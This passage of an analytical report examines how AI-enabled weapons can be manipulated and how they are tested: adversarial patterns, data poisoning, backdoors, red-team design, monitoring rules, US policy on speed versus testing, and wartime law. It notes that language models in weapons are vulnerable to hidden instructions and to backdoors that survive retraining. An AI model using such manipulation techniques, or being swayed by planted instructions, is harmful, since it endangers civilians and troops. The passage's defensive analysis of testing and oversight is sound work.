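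Military planning is moving towards the bottom row. American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Such systems would attack faster and give people less chance to intervene, so $r$ and $t$ would both rise.

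### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Patterns that fool one kind of sensor | Hiding from just one of the sensors |
| Limits on area, time and target type | Long failures and distant victims | Victims inside the limits; a false position |
| Refusal to fire when uncertain | Crude patterns that produce low or conflicting scores | Patterns designed to produce a high score |
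| Protected data and updates | Poisoning, tampering and theft of the model | Objects placed in front of the camera |
| Logs | Repeated attacks and disputes about the cause | The first attack |
| A way to abort | The rest of an attack already under way | A jammed link, or an operator who doesn't notice |
| Rapid withdrawal of the model | Use of the same trick across a fleet | The loss of the weapon, which may be the adversary's aim |

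A second sensor of a different kind makes a false target harder to create. The pattern on Beta's turtles would not fool a radar that can detect metal weapons. If a pattern fools the camera 60% of the time and an independent second sensor 10% of the time, a gun that fires only when both sensors report a rifle would fire on 6% of the people carrying the pattern. A gun that fires when either sensor reports one would fire on 64%, compared with 60% for the camera alone. But requiring both sensors to agree also makes it easier for a soldier to avoid detection, because he has to fool only one of them.

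Safeguards that look independent may not be. Three safeguards should have protected the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003: the recognition software, the identification system and the operator who had to approve the shot. In practice, the aircraft's safety depended mostly on the software. According to Scharre, the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and nobody had fixed it. The operator accepted the software's classification, and an Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

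Limits on area, time and target type hold even when an adversary has completely fooled the model, provided that ordinary software outside the model enforces them. If a drone must land after ten minutes, it has only that long to attack wrong targets. A gun restricted to vehicles won't fire when the model labels something a "rifle". But the limits don't protect people who fall within them, such as the villagers who lived in the town where Alpha's guns stood. An adversary can also shift the permitted area by spoofing satellite navigation. Inertial sensors, which track the weapon's own acceleration, can check its position without an outside signal. Their error grows with time, so they work best on short flights.

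It can be hard to say exactly which targets a limit allows. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A longer search also gives an adversary more chances to show the drones something other than the tanks.

Telling a weapon to hold fire when it is uncertain helps less than it could, because models are not good at recognising their own uncertainty. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force, warned that models can't reliably detect inputs unlike their training data: "they do not know what they do not know". An attacker can make this worse by designing an input to produce a confident wrong answer. Holding fire is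 also not always safe. A sentry gun can wait for a person to look, but a ship's gun facing an incoming missile has only seconds to fire, so an attacker could benefit from making it hesitate.

The National Academies committee thought that adversaries were most likely to reach an AI system's data, model or output by breaking into the computers around it. It called strong cyber defence the first line of protection against probably most attacks, but acknowledged that camouflage and poisoned data could get past it. Good records help when that happens. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules, in effect since September 8, 2026, that require software teams to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test code. Teams must also treat AI-written code as unverified and have a person approve AI-made changes to safety-critical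 functions. A similar record for the model inside each weapon would let a deployer find every weapon affected by a poisoned dataset, although it wouldn't reveal that the dataset was poisoned.

An abort command works only if someone notices the problem and the command arrives in time. Scharre compares it to the steering wheel in a self-driving car. On a busy highway, the wheel gives an inattentive passenger "merely the illusion of control", but in a slow car, an attentive driver can use it to prevent a disaster. If designers made a weapon stop whenever it lost contact with its operator, an adversary could disable it by jamming the link, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

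Investigators need logs after the first attack, but a single-use drone destroys any logs it carries when it attacks. Scharre notes that a drone that needs approval to attack could send its operator an image of the target over a fairly low-bandwidth link. If it had a link, a drone that attacks without approval could send the same image just before it attacks, which would at least preserve the evidence.

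Withdrawing a compromised model quickly takes preparation. The deployer needs a list of the weapons that run it, a way to reach them and something to run instead. The previous version of the model may have the same flaw, so a mode in which an operator selects every target is a safer fallback. With such a mode, Alpha might have kept its guns in service under human control instead of losing them all. A weapon that doesn't respond to a recall can cause trouble even if it never fires. Scharre compares such a weapon to a "mad guard dog" and warns that it could close off an area much as a minefield does.

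### Why a clean test record proves little

Suppose that testers show a sentry gun 3,000 people carrying ordinary objects, and it never identifies one as a target. If the true rate of false positives is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Even so, a gun that inspects 2,000 people a day could make nearly two false identifications a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean trials. The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 frames of the same twenty people walking past would be much weaker evidence.

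Even very rare failures occur when a weapon is used widely enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 60 Patriot batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Scharre cites a Pentagon advisory board's estimate that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

More seriously, the 0.1% applies only to people and objects like those in the test. None of the 3,000 people carried one of Beta's turtles, so the test result would be the same even if the gun would fire on 80% of people carrying one.

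Tests can miss even predictable conditions. Scharre writes that when eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers knew about the date line, but their tests hadn't revealed how crossing it would affect the software. An adversary would deliberately search for gaps like this one, which came to light without anyone looking for it.

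Testers can add adversarial patterns to their tests, but they can't try them all. A grid of ten by ten black and white squares has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, before anyone varies its size, colour or position. The National Academies committee concluded that testing a model against every possible backdoor trigger is intractable. Ordinary tests can still catch poisoning that makes the model worse overall.

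### What a sound adversarial test includes

The testers first need a threat model. For Alpha's guns, they might assume that Beta has captured one gun, can hand objects to villagers but can't enter Alpha's network, and wants the guns to label those objects as rifles. A different aim would require a different test, because a gun that reliably spots camouflaged soldiers may still mistake a villager's turtle for a rifle and fire. The testers should therefore measure false positives on civilians and on friendly troops separately from missed enemies.

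A red team, a group that plays the adversary, then tries to make the weapon fail. It should know about the defences and change its method whenever a defence works, because many published defences failed once someone who knew about them attacked. It should have at least the access that the threat model gives Beta, and preferably more, since secrets leak. It should also try crude methods such as glare, smoke and static. If the team prints a pattern, it also needs to test an unpatterned object of the same size to find out whether the pattern caused the effect.

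When the red team succeeds, the deployer has found a definite weakness. If the team fails, the deployer learns only that these people couldn't fool the weapon with the time and access they had, so the report should state both. "Six people with full access failed for eight weeks" is useful to a commander, though it can't be converted into a failure rate for the weapon.

Testers should run the whole weapon, with its ability to fire disabled, at real distances and in real weather. The test should include the actual rule for deciding whether to fire based on the model's label, and operators who don't know when the attack will come. Laboratory results can make an attack look stronger than it is, as RAND's test with the Jeep showed. A laboratory test of the model alone would also miss an attack that exploits a tired operator or a false message from another drone.

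DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to provide tests of this kind. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) acknowledged that most demonstrations of attacks on AI had taken place in laboratories and didn't necessarily show how well the attacks would work in military operations. SABER is meant to create a red team that attacks actual ground and air systems, combining physical patterns, attacks on the model, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. In March 2025, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that SABER would examine autonomous systems that might enter service within one to three years. These accounts describe plans. No results appear to have reached the news by early December 2026, when some of those systems could already be in service.

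Testing has to continue after the weapon enters service, because retraining a model to stop one attack can leave it open to others, as KataGo's developer found. A deployer can't repeat an eight-week exercise for every small update, but it can have a program rerun all the known attacks each time and bring the red team back when the model, a sensor or the firing rule changes. A September 2026 Pentagon memo on weapons against drones bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That rule removes wasteful duplication, but its effect on a weapon with a trained model depends on whether retraining counts as a material change. Retraining should count, because it can alter responses that nobody intended to change.

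Monitoring is the last defence against attacks that the tests missed. At the error rate assumed earlier, Alpha's guns make 0.2 ordinary false identifications a day. Over a ten-hour day that averages 0.02 an hour, and the chance of two or more in the same hour is

$$1 - e^{-0.02}(1 + 0.02) \approx 0.0002.$$

Alpha could require human approval for further shots once the guns have identified two "rifles" within an hour. Ordinary mistakes would trigger this rule about once every 500 days. On the Friday of the turtles, it would have taken effect after two victims instead of dozens. An attack by Beta's soldiers could also trigger it, so Alpha would need someone ready to approve shots immediately. The National Academies committee recommended testing the monitor too, by making the model fail in a simulated backdoor attack and checking that the monitor detects the failure.

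### What US policy requires

American policy already requires much of this. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also requires AI in weapons to resist adversarial attacks and spoofing. Its definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys, false signals and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, so a deployer can't claim that manipulation falls outside the rules.

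A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. Before fielding, officials must verify that the deployer can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. Later software changes need further testing to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features. The testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

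Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those of the approved version. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend a base or ship by shooting at incoming missiles. Guns like Alpha's wouldn't qualify for that exception because they shoot at people.

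The directive bans no particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when it came out. It also leaves a lot to the people who apply it. It sets no maximum failure rate and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It doesn't specify how much a red team should know or how long it should try. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause doesn't mention the separate testing rules, but without the review fewer people would check that anyone had followed them.

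Decision-support systems are a larger gap. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, which may leave out software that recommends a target to an officer who then chooses a separate missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that definition, weapons testing would also cover false entries in a target database.

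The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, covers more systems than the American directive but is less specific about testing a weapon against an adversary. It applies to military AI in general, including software that only advises people. It requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement".

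It is uncertain how closely American projects follow their own guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and the survey covered the Pentagon's broader AI guidelines, so it doesn't show that anyone has broken the directive.

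In a memorandum on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The update was therefore due in early September and the testing methods in early October. Crowell & Moring thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI in war, while Tan argued that the definitions needed only tightening. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon will keep the requirement to test against adaptive adversaries.

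## How does pressure to field weapons quickly affect their robustness?

A project team that is running late can save weeks by cutting back on red-teaming and retesting, and still deliver a weapon that passes its ordinary tests. The first demonstration will show whether a sentry gun can turn and fire, but if the gun shoots people who carry a certain pattern, nobody will know until someone brings that pattern.

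### What a deadline cuts

| Step | What a team short of time may do | What an adversary may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Checking data | Download a public model without tracing where it came from | A backdoor that stays in the finished weapon |
| Red-teaming | Shorten the exercise, or give the red team less access | A weakness that a longer search would have found |
| Retesting | Rerun only the ordinary tests after an update | A new weakness created by the retraining |
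| Operator training | Teach crews to use the weapon but not how it fails | Operators who accept a manipulated output |

Suppose a gun has one serious weakness and a red team has a 15% chance of finding it in any given week. The chance of still missing it after $w$ weeks is $0.85^w$, so cutting the exercise from eight weeks to two raises that chance from 27% to 72%. A team that finds nothing will report "no weakness found" in either case, so the shorter exercise looks just as reassuring unless the report gives its length. An adversary can keep looking for as long as the gun is in service.

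Training is also easy to shorten, because a crew can learn to operate an AI system long before it learns the system's limits. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that troops have to understand those limits and recognise when they shouldn't leave a decision to the system.

The people who set schedules also learn about delays sooner than they learn about weaknesses. A late delivery is obvious immediately and a particular manager has to explain it, but a missed weakness may be discovered years later under a different manager, or never if no enemy looks for it. Until then, a fragile weapon can have the same service record as a robust one, and the skipped tests will seem unnecessary.

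### Washington's push for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, adopted a new AI strategy on January 9. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth didn't define the word, but by the usual definition, a gun that an enemy has tricked into shooting villagers is misaligned.

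Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. An eight-week red-team exercise that began on the release date would end almost four weeks after that deadline, though testers could start sooner if the developer gave them early access. The deadline applies to large general-purpose models, so it matters more for decision-support systems than for the small recognition model inside a drone.

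The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth named "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, so the board could perhaps waive the directive's requirement for tests against adaptive adversaries. No such waiver appears to have become public.

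The metrics officials must report may matter as much as the requirements they can waive. The AI office must report every month on how fast the strategy's seven leading projects deploy their systems. One of these projects develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The office must also rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact. The unclassified text sets no measure of adversarial robustness. Managers will therefore have a number to show for delivering two months early, but not for spending that time making a detector harder to fool.

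President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also calls for rigorous testing and a test range for national-security AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift towards putting adoption first, while the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. The wording supports the second reading, but agencies also need people to carry out the safeguards.

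The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including conditions outside those the system was built for. This definition is weak against adversarial manipulation because it doesn't mention an enemy who picks the circumstances, so a contractor could satisfy it with tests in fog and snow. Another clause is almost impossibly strict. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. No known image recogniser could literally meet that requirement if the adversary were allowed to put objects in front of its camera. Neither clause specifies how hard testers should try to make a system fail.

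The memorandum gave agencies until early October to submit standard testing methods, which might answer that question. It allows them to keep the methods classified, so they may have met the deadline even though no version has been published.

### The counter-drone memo

The clearest instructions about delay concern weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that a September 28 memo requires officials to treat slow approvals as an operational risk. Hegseth wants a single process that approves tested systems to connect to military networks in days or weeks instead of months. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish their review of a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Officials should also issue interim or conditional approvals when testing points to "low or manageable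 risk".

How well that condition protects troops depends on the testing. If nobody tried to fool the weapon during the tests, the results will indicate low risk even if it is easy to fool. A counter-drone gun that mistakes a friendly drone or a light aircraft for an intruder could cause the sort of incident an adversary might want.

The memo also makes refusing harder than approving. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Under a corrected version dated November 5, officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). ExecutiveGov's summary lists no matching record for approvals that prove premature. An official who doubts a weapon's robustness therefore has to defend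 those doubts in writing, probably without a test result to support them.

The corrected version also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review". According to a footnote, the change removes references to a particular legal post, which the line mentioned. The deletion therefore doesn't show that the Pentagon has stopped reviewing weapons before fielding them. The department's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memo doesn't authorise anyone to compromise the safety of the public or troops.

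### Fewer people to check

On May 27, 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of the office that oversees realistic trials of its major weapons. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

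The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. The testing office has since regained some of its civilian posts.

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
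| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber assessment group, whose work is probably closest to adversarial testing, has almost recovered from the cuts, but the land warfare group has not. The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, a drop that GAO attributes to several causes. Dividing programmes by posts gives about three per post before the cuts, nearly six just after, and just under four in January 2026.

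The totals don't reflect a loss of expertise. Staff told GAO that they had to cover types of weapon they didn't know well, and that this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

Members of Congress who want the cuts to the testing office reversed point to weapons that reach troops by a faster route meant for prototypes and rapid fielding. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), they cite GAO's finding that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such projects in February 2026. Some of the testing office's staff feared that the armed services might use this route to avoid operational tests. The letter puts the number of civilian posts before the cuts at 126 rather than 89, possibly because of a different counting method.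 The members also complain that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the remaining testers find.

GAO's October survey of AI projects covers more technical ground but is less informative about haste. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one project each, and the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common a problem is across several hundred. The survey found risks and gaps in monitoring. Four officials also told GAO that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's "Responsible AI" principles, according to KJZZ. These principles are guidance rather than rules.

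Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) describes two answers that matter more for manipulation. The Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data and algorithms. That would make it harder to search for a backdoor. The Marine Corps said that tools for applying responsible AI principles weren't available on classified systems, where an army would keep much of its targeting data.

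The department's oversight was thin before the 2026 strategy. The council that coordinates responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials blamed the council's lapse on other work, including guidance on generative AI. The lapse began before Trump returned to office, so the 2026 strategy can't have caused it.

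The survey also came too early to measure the strategy's effects. Officials answered it between June 12 and August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and Hegseth signed the strategy about five months later.

The evidence shows that the Pentagon has fewer people checking its weapons and that those who remain are under more pressure, but not that any weapon has become easier to fool. Testing that would require a red team to attack comparable weapons, some built on a normal schedule and some on a shortened one, with the same access and for the same length of time. Nobody has published such a comparison. A shorter search by fewer people would probably find fewer weaknesses, but we don't know how many more now go unnoticed.

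### Haste in other armies

The most suggestive wartime case is the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia. If the Ukrainian account is right, Russia sent it into combat without encrypting its computer, which let Ukraine recover its target list. Encryption would have made the drone's recogniser harder to copy and study, though not harder to fool. It isn't known whether Russia left out encryption to save time, money or weight.

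Ukraine has a stronger reason to hurry than any NATO member, yet its rules still slow the final stage of targeting by keeping AI out of it. The tenfold rise in its successful AI-guided strikes suggests that it nonetheless fielded the technology widely and quickly. An army can therefore adopt the guidance software at wartime speed while withholding the function that an adversary could most easily turn on civilians.

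NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, six months after stating the requirement, and described the purchase as one of the fastest in its history. The speed doesn't necessarily mean the system was poorly tested, because the American version was already in use. But NATO's data, users and likely attackers differ from those of the American version, and NATO has not published any adversarial tests of its version.

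Public evidence on China covers experts' concerns more than fielding schedules. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI in war. Chinese defence experts wrote that their own side had trouble with data, testing and network security, and some doubted that the systems would be trustworthy enough. These experts don't set the army's timetable, and China may have made progress since. Still, their articles suggest that American officials shouldn't assume China can field reliable AI weapons simply by skipping safeguards.

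### The case for fielding early

Delay can also kill people. A better defence might have saved the six American soldiers whom an Iranian drone killed at Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to Air University, the Pentagon's inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical bases in the United States exposed to drones. A commander who watches unknown drones circle a base every night while waiting for someone to sign a form has good reason to be angry about the delay.

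The gains from AI can be large as well. A 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of drones with software that steers them through the final approach at 70–80%, compared with 10–20% for drones under manual control. At the midpoints of these ranges, Ukraine would need an average of $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$ manually piloted drones per hit, but only $1/0.75 \approx 1.3$ with the software. An army short of drones and pilots would lose a lot by going six months without it. More accurate weapons might also spare some civilians, if they attack the right targets.

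Deterrence is another reason to field weapons quickly. If an enemy is deciding this year whether to attack, a weapon that arrives next year will do nothing to discourage it. This holds only if the enemy expects the weapon to work. An enemy that has found out how to make it shoot at its owner may be less deterred.

Supporters of speed also argue that weapons improve through use, because no test range can reproduce a battlefield's smoke, jamming and improvisation, and troops find faults that engineers would never think of. Hegseth's strategy calls for feedback from operators "within days not years" and for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". Fast updates would help against manipulation. Developers might fix a newly discovered weakness within weeks, as RAND's researchers expected, but if an army needed nine months to approve the update, every weapon would stay exposed until then.

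Field use, however, reveals ordinary faults better than adversarial ones. If dust makes a gun fail, its crew will find out on the first dusty day and report it. But a backdoor gives the crew no sign of a problem until the enemy triggers it, and a patient enemy will wait for a moment that matters. An update after that comes too late for the people the gun has already shot. Each update can also introduce new weaknesses, so updating quickly is safe only if retesting is quick too.

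Some of the delay Hegseth wants to remove does nothing for robustness. A drone detector doesn't become harder to fool while it waits for a radio frequency or while a second service repeats an identical safety review. GAO has also argued for faster methods, recommending in a December 2025 report on weapons testing that the Pentagon bring in testers early and test in repeated short rounds, partly on digital copies of the weapon. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter from members of Congress, it had not acted on any of them by then. Early, repeated testing would save time and find more weaknesses, so it is hard to see why the department would start by dismissing testers.

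### What if the other side won't wait?

Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, and one of its headings is "Speed wins." The argument for speed is that if a rival is going to field its weapons anyway, a country that stops to test only falls behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Knowing more about rivals' progress can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind will cut its precautions to catch up. Each team may be acting sensibly given what the others do, but all of them end up less safe than if they had agreed to slow down.

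The model concerns a single prize that the first team wins, whereas armies field new weapons year after year and can copy each other. Scharre argued in a 2021 essay, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, that military AI doesn't fit the usual definition of an arms race, but he still worried that competition would push countries to cut corners on testing.

In most races, a country that skimps on safety takes a risk in exchange for a lead over its rival. If its weapons are easy to manipulate, it also gives that rival a way to attack it. That should make an army less willing to rush, but only if it knows about the weakness. A rushed army is less likely to know, so its leaders may react to a rival's new drones without seeing the flaw in their own.

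### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 this disagreement about readiness became a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Hegseth's strategy had ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every AI services contract within 180 days and to use models free of restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already part of Maven, refused to drop two restrictions, which barred the Pentagon from using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons.

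Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second restriction in a statement on February 26. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that today's leading AI models weren't reliable enough to control them and would endanger troops and civilians. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

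The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude in either way, but it objected to a company deciding what the armed forces may do. In its view, the law and the chain of command already set the limits, elected leaders and commanders answer for the results, and a supplier's private rules could interfere during an operation. When talks failed, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 later ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and on October 13 it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny.

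A language model that controlled a weapon would have the weaknesses of other language models, including vulnerability to instructions hidden in text and to backdoors that survive later training. The Pentagon has not published tests showing that any such model could resist these attacks in a weapon. A supplier that can alter or switch off a model remotely is also a possible route for sabotage, by its own staff or by someone who breaks into its systems, so an army has good reason to insist on controlling updates.

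Neither position would make a weapon robust. If Anthropic keeps its restriction, the Pentagon can buy a model from a company without one, and that model may be easier to manipulate. If the Pentagon gets "any lawful use", it still has to test whether the model works when an enemy is trying to fool it. A contract could allow every lawful use and still require the supplier to give red teams full access, which would help with the problem the Air Force described to GAO.

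### When is a delay worth it?

Suppose that an army could field a weapon now or spend six months testing it and repairing what the tests find. Waiting would cost 60 units of benefit, counting everything the weapon would have done in that time. If an enemy exploits a flaw, the harm is 500 units. Let $B$ be the benefit lost by waiting, $H$ the harm, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the chances of exploitation without and with the delay. Waiting is the better choice if

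$$(p_0 - p_1)\,H > B.$$

The chance of exploitation without the delay is 20%, so fielding now has an expected cost of 100.

| | Field now | Wait, and the chance falls to 5% | Wait, and it falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Expected harm | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Total cost | 100 | 85 | 110 |

If six months of testing cuts the chance from 20% to 5%, it reduces expected harm by 75 units, which is more than the 60 units lost by waiting. If it cuts the chance by only ten percentage points, it reduces expected harm by 50 units, and fielding the weapon immediately is better. The break-even point is 12 percentage points. An army that spends the six months waiting for signatures loses the 60 units without lowering the chance at all.

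The hardest number to estimate is the chance of exploitation, because it depends on the enemy as well as the weapon. It is roughly

$$p = f \times s,$$

where $f$ is the chance that the weapon has an exploitable flaw and $s$ the chance that the enemy finds and uses it. Let testing cut $f$ from 40% to 10%. With $s$ at 50%, this gives the 20% and 5% used above. The right decision changes if the enemy tries less hard.

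| Chance that the enemy finds and uses a flaw | Expected harm avoided by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | Field now |
| 50% | 75 | Wait |
| 90% | 135 | Wait |

Enemies will put more effort into attacking a weapon that is common, dangerous and embarrassing to its owner when it fails. They may not bother with ten experimental guns at a remote outpost, but a thousand guns in occupied towns would be worth their time. An army that fields a few guns, sees no attacks for a year and then orders a thousand has measured the rate of attack when it was lowest.

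An army can also field a weapon with restrictions. Suppose it uses the weapon during the six months of testing but has a person look at the camera picture and approve each shot. It loses 15 units of benefit instead of 60, and because the operator can stop after the first mistake, an exploited flaw does 100 units of harm instead of 500. Even if the whole 20% risk fell within those six months, the expected harm would be 20 units. Adding the 25 units of expected harm that remain after testing brings the total loss to 60, which is less than under either of the other options.

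The interim approvals in Hegseth's counter-drone memo could work like this, since officials can attach conditions and an end date to them. The risk falls to 5% if a red team spends the six months before that date attacking the weapon and engineers repair the flaws it finds. If officials renew the approval without this work and let the weapon fire by itself, the army again faces a 20% chance of losing 500.

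## Who is legally responsible when a manipulated weapon kills?

When an enemy manipulates an army's gun so that it shoots villagers, each side can say that the other carried out the attack. The army owned the gun and switched it on, but the enemy made it fire. No treaty deals specifically with such a case, so lawyers have to apply general rules, most of them written for people who aim their own weapons.

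### Attacks, ruses and perfidy

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, though many of its rules also bind states as customary law. The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or in defence.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions by checking the target as far as feasible, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

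People conducting a military operation that isn't an attack must still take constant care to spare civilians, but they don't have to weigh likely civilian deaths against the military gain, as attackers do. If handing out the patterned turtles was an attack, Beta had all the duties of an attacker. If it was only a countermeasure, most of those duties stayed with Alpha.

Deception is lawful in itself, and camouflage, decoys and false radio messages are all permitted ruses of war. But Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which is deception that exploits the enemy's respect for the law. For example, a soldier commits perfidy by pretending to be a Red Cross worker to get close and shoot an enemy.

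### Two possible attackers

Lawyers could treat Alpha as the attacker and Beta as having used a ruse. Kwik points out that a bomb that misses because of misdirection is still an attack by the side that dropped it. He also cites a manual on air and missile warfare that lists false optical and electronic signals as lawful ruses, a description that fits adversarial patterns fairly well. On this view, Alpha should have expected tricks, and a deployer that releases weapons with badly poisoned AI may be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

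Another view is that Beta attacked the villagers through Alpha's guns. On this view, a plastic turtle can be a means of attack even though it isn't violent in itself, just as computer code can. As cyber operations spread, many states and legal experts came to judge them by their results, and they count code as an attack if whoever wrote it can expect it to kill, injure or destroy.

Blame is easier to assign when the trick is obvious. If a tank crew obeyed a fake radio order to attack its own side and killed a soldier and several shoppers, Kwik expects people would blame the crew's stupidity. It is harder to blame a deployer whose weapon was fooled by a pattern no human could have noticed.

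### The Oslo Manual and Boothby's parry

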